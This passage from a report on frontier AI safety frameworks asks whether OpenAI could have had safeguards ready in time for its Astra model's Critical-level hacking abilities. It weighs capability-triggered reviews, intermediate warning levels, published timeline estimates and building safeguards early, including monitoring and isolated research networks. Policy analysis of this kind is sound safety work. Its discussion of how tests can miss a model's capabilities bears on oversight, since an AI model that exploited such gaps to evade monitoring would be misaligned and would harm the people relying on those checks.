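| Treat another company's result as a warning | April 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview's hacking results | About 4 months |
| Hold the yearly review on the last permitted day | 15 April 2026 | Almost 4 months |
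| Add a warning level between High and Critical | June 2026 at the latest, with GPT-5.6 Sol | At least 5 weeks |
| Publish an estimate of when a model will reach Critical | Any time | Depends on the estimate |

Whether these gains would have been enough depends on how long the safeguards took. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the alarm, so it needed about four weeks for safeguards that it considered good enough. It published a fuller account of its safeguards on 18 November, 103 days after the alarm, but that account also covered later models, so about 15 weeks is a cautious estimate for the more complete version.

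To finish by 7 August, OpenAI would have had to start the four-week version around 11 July and the 15-week version in late April. Starting in February would have been early enough for both, and starting on 15 April would have been just early enough. In practice, both versions would have needed a somewhat earlier start, because Astra had its abilities before OpenAI finished measuring them, and staff may work more slowly when there is no emergency.

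**Reviews triggered by capability** would have helped most reliably. OpenAI could have promised that, once a model reached High, it would specify the safeguards for Critical within a month and start building them. This rule adapts to the pace of progress without requiring anyone to predict when the next level will arrive. It could fail if a model skipped a level, or if the tests missed that a model had reached High.

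Karnofsky's objection to unreachable goals would count against the rule if it required protection against the most capable states. The objection applies less to the safeguards OpenAI added, such as isolated networks and broader monitoring. OpenAI built much of this within weeks, so the goal was reachable.

More frequent scheduled reviews would have added little by themselves. Even monthly reviews would have achieved nothing if they left the text unchanged, and a yearly review on 15 April would have been early enough if it had led OpenAI to start work. Testing during training might have given OpenAI more warning about Astra itself, but how much more depends on training dates that the company hasn't published.

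**Earlier warning levels** would have helped if OpenAI had a test that could measure partial progress. The AI Security Institute's hardest network would have been unsuitable because its results are all-or-nothing, but Irregular's 226 challenges would have been much better. Sol solved 34 and Astra 86, so Sol, which existed by June, would have reached a warning level of 30. That would have left enough time for the four-week safeguards but not the 15-week ones.

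It is easy to choose 30 after seeing the results, but a company choosing beforehand might have picked 60 and received no warning, or 10 and received one too early to be taken seriously. Several levels would be safer than one. The first could require only a plan, so a false alarm there would waste little effort. The second could start the building work, and the third could limit further training.

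**Published timeline estimates** have a mixed record. Anthropic's estimate of early 2027 for automated research was off by only a few months, but its safety plan did not allow for even a small error. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project were further off. They calculated in November that AI was already speeding up AI progress as much as they had projected in *AI 2027* for five months later.

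An estimate is more useful if it gives a range and the company plans for the early end. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, but models reached about 40, the forecast's 80th percentile. A company that had planned for 24 hours would have been late. Planning for 40 would have made it ready by giving it about 2.7 more months, the time models take to go from 24 to 40 hours at the newest pace.

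Publishing the estimate also lets outsiders compare it with what happens. Naam wants companies to compete to publish more about how their models perform in real work, and criticises Anthropic for removing so much evidence from METR's assessment. Anthropic had a legitimate reason not to help its competitors, but a date range for the next threshold would reveal much less than research data and would still give governments and customers time to prepare.

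**Building safeguards before they are needed** doesn't create an earlier warning, but it means that a company can manage with a later one. The effect is large. Suppose a company tests every six months and needs 3.4 months, or about 15 weeks, to build its safeguards. At the newest pace, its alarm would have to go off while the model's time horizon was still a factor of

2^((6 + 3.4)/3.6) ≈ 6.1

below the dangerous level. If the safeguards already exist, a factor of 3.2 is enough. Testing every three months instead, without building anything early, would reduce it to 3.4. Early building therefore helps about as much as testing twice as often, and unlike more frequent testing, it still helps when the tests miss something.

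Longer look-ahead also makes it easier to decide calmly. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra took "years of research and big bets". Once a company has invested that much in a finished model, it is under great pressure to conclude that its new safeguards are good enough.

Building early works best for general protections, such as secure research networks and monitoring, which companies will need for almost any dangerous model. Filters against a particular kind of misuse are harder to prepare in advance, because engineers may have to see what the new model can do before they know what to block. However, a company can finish those filters just before release.
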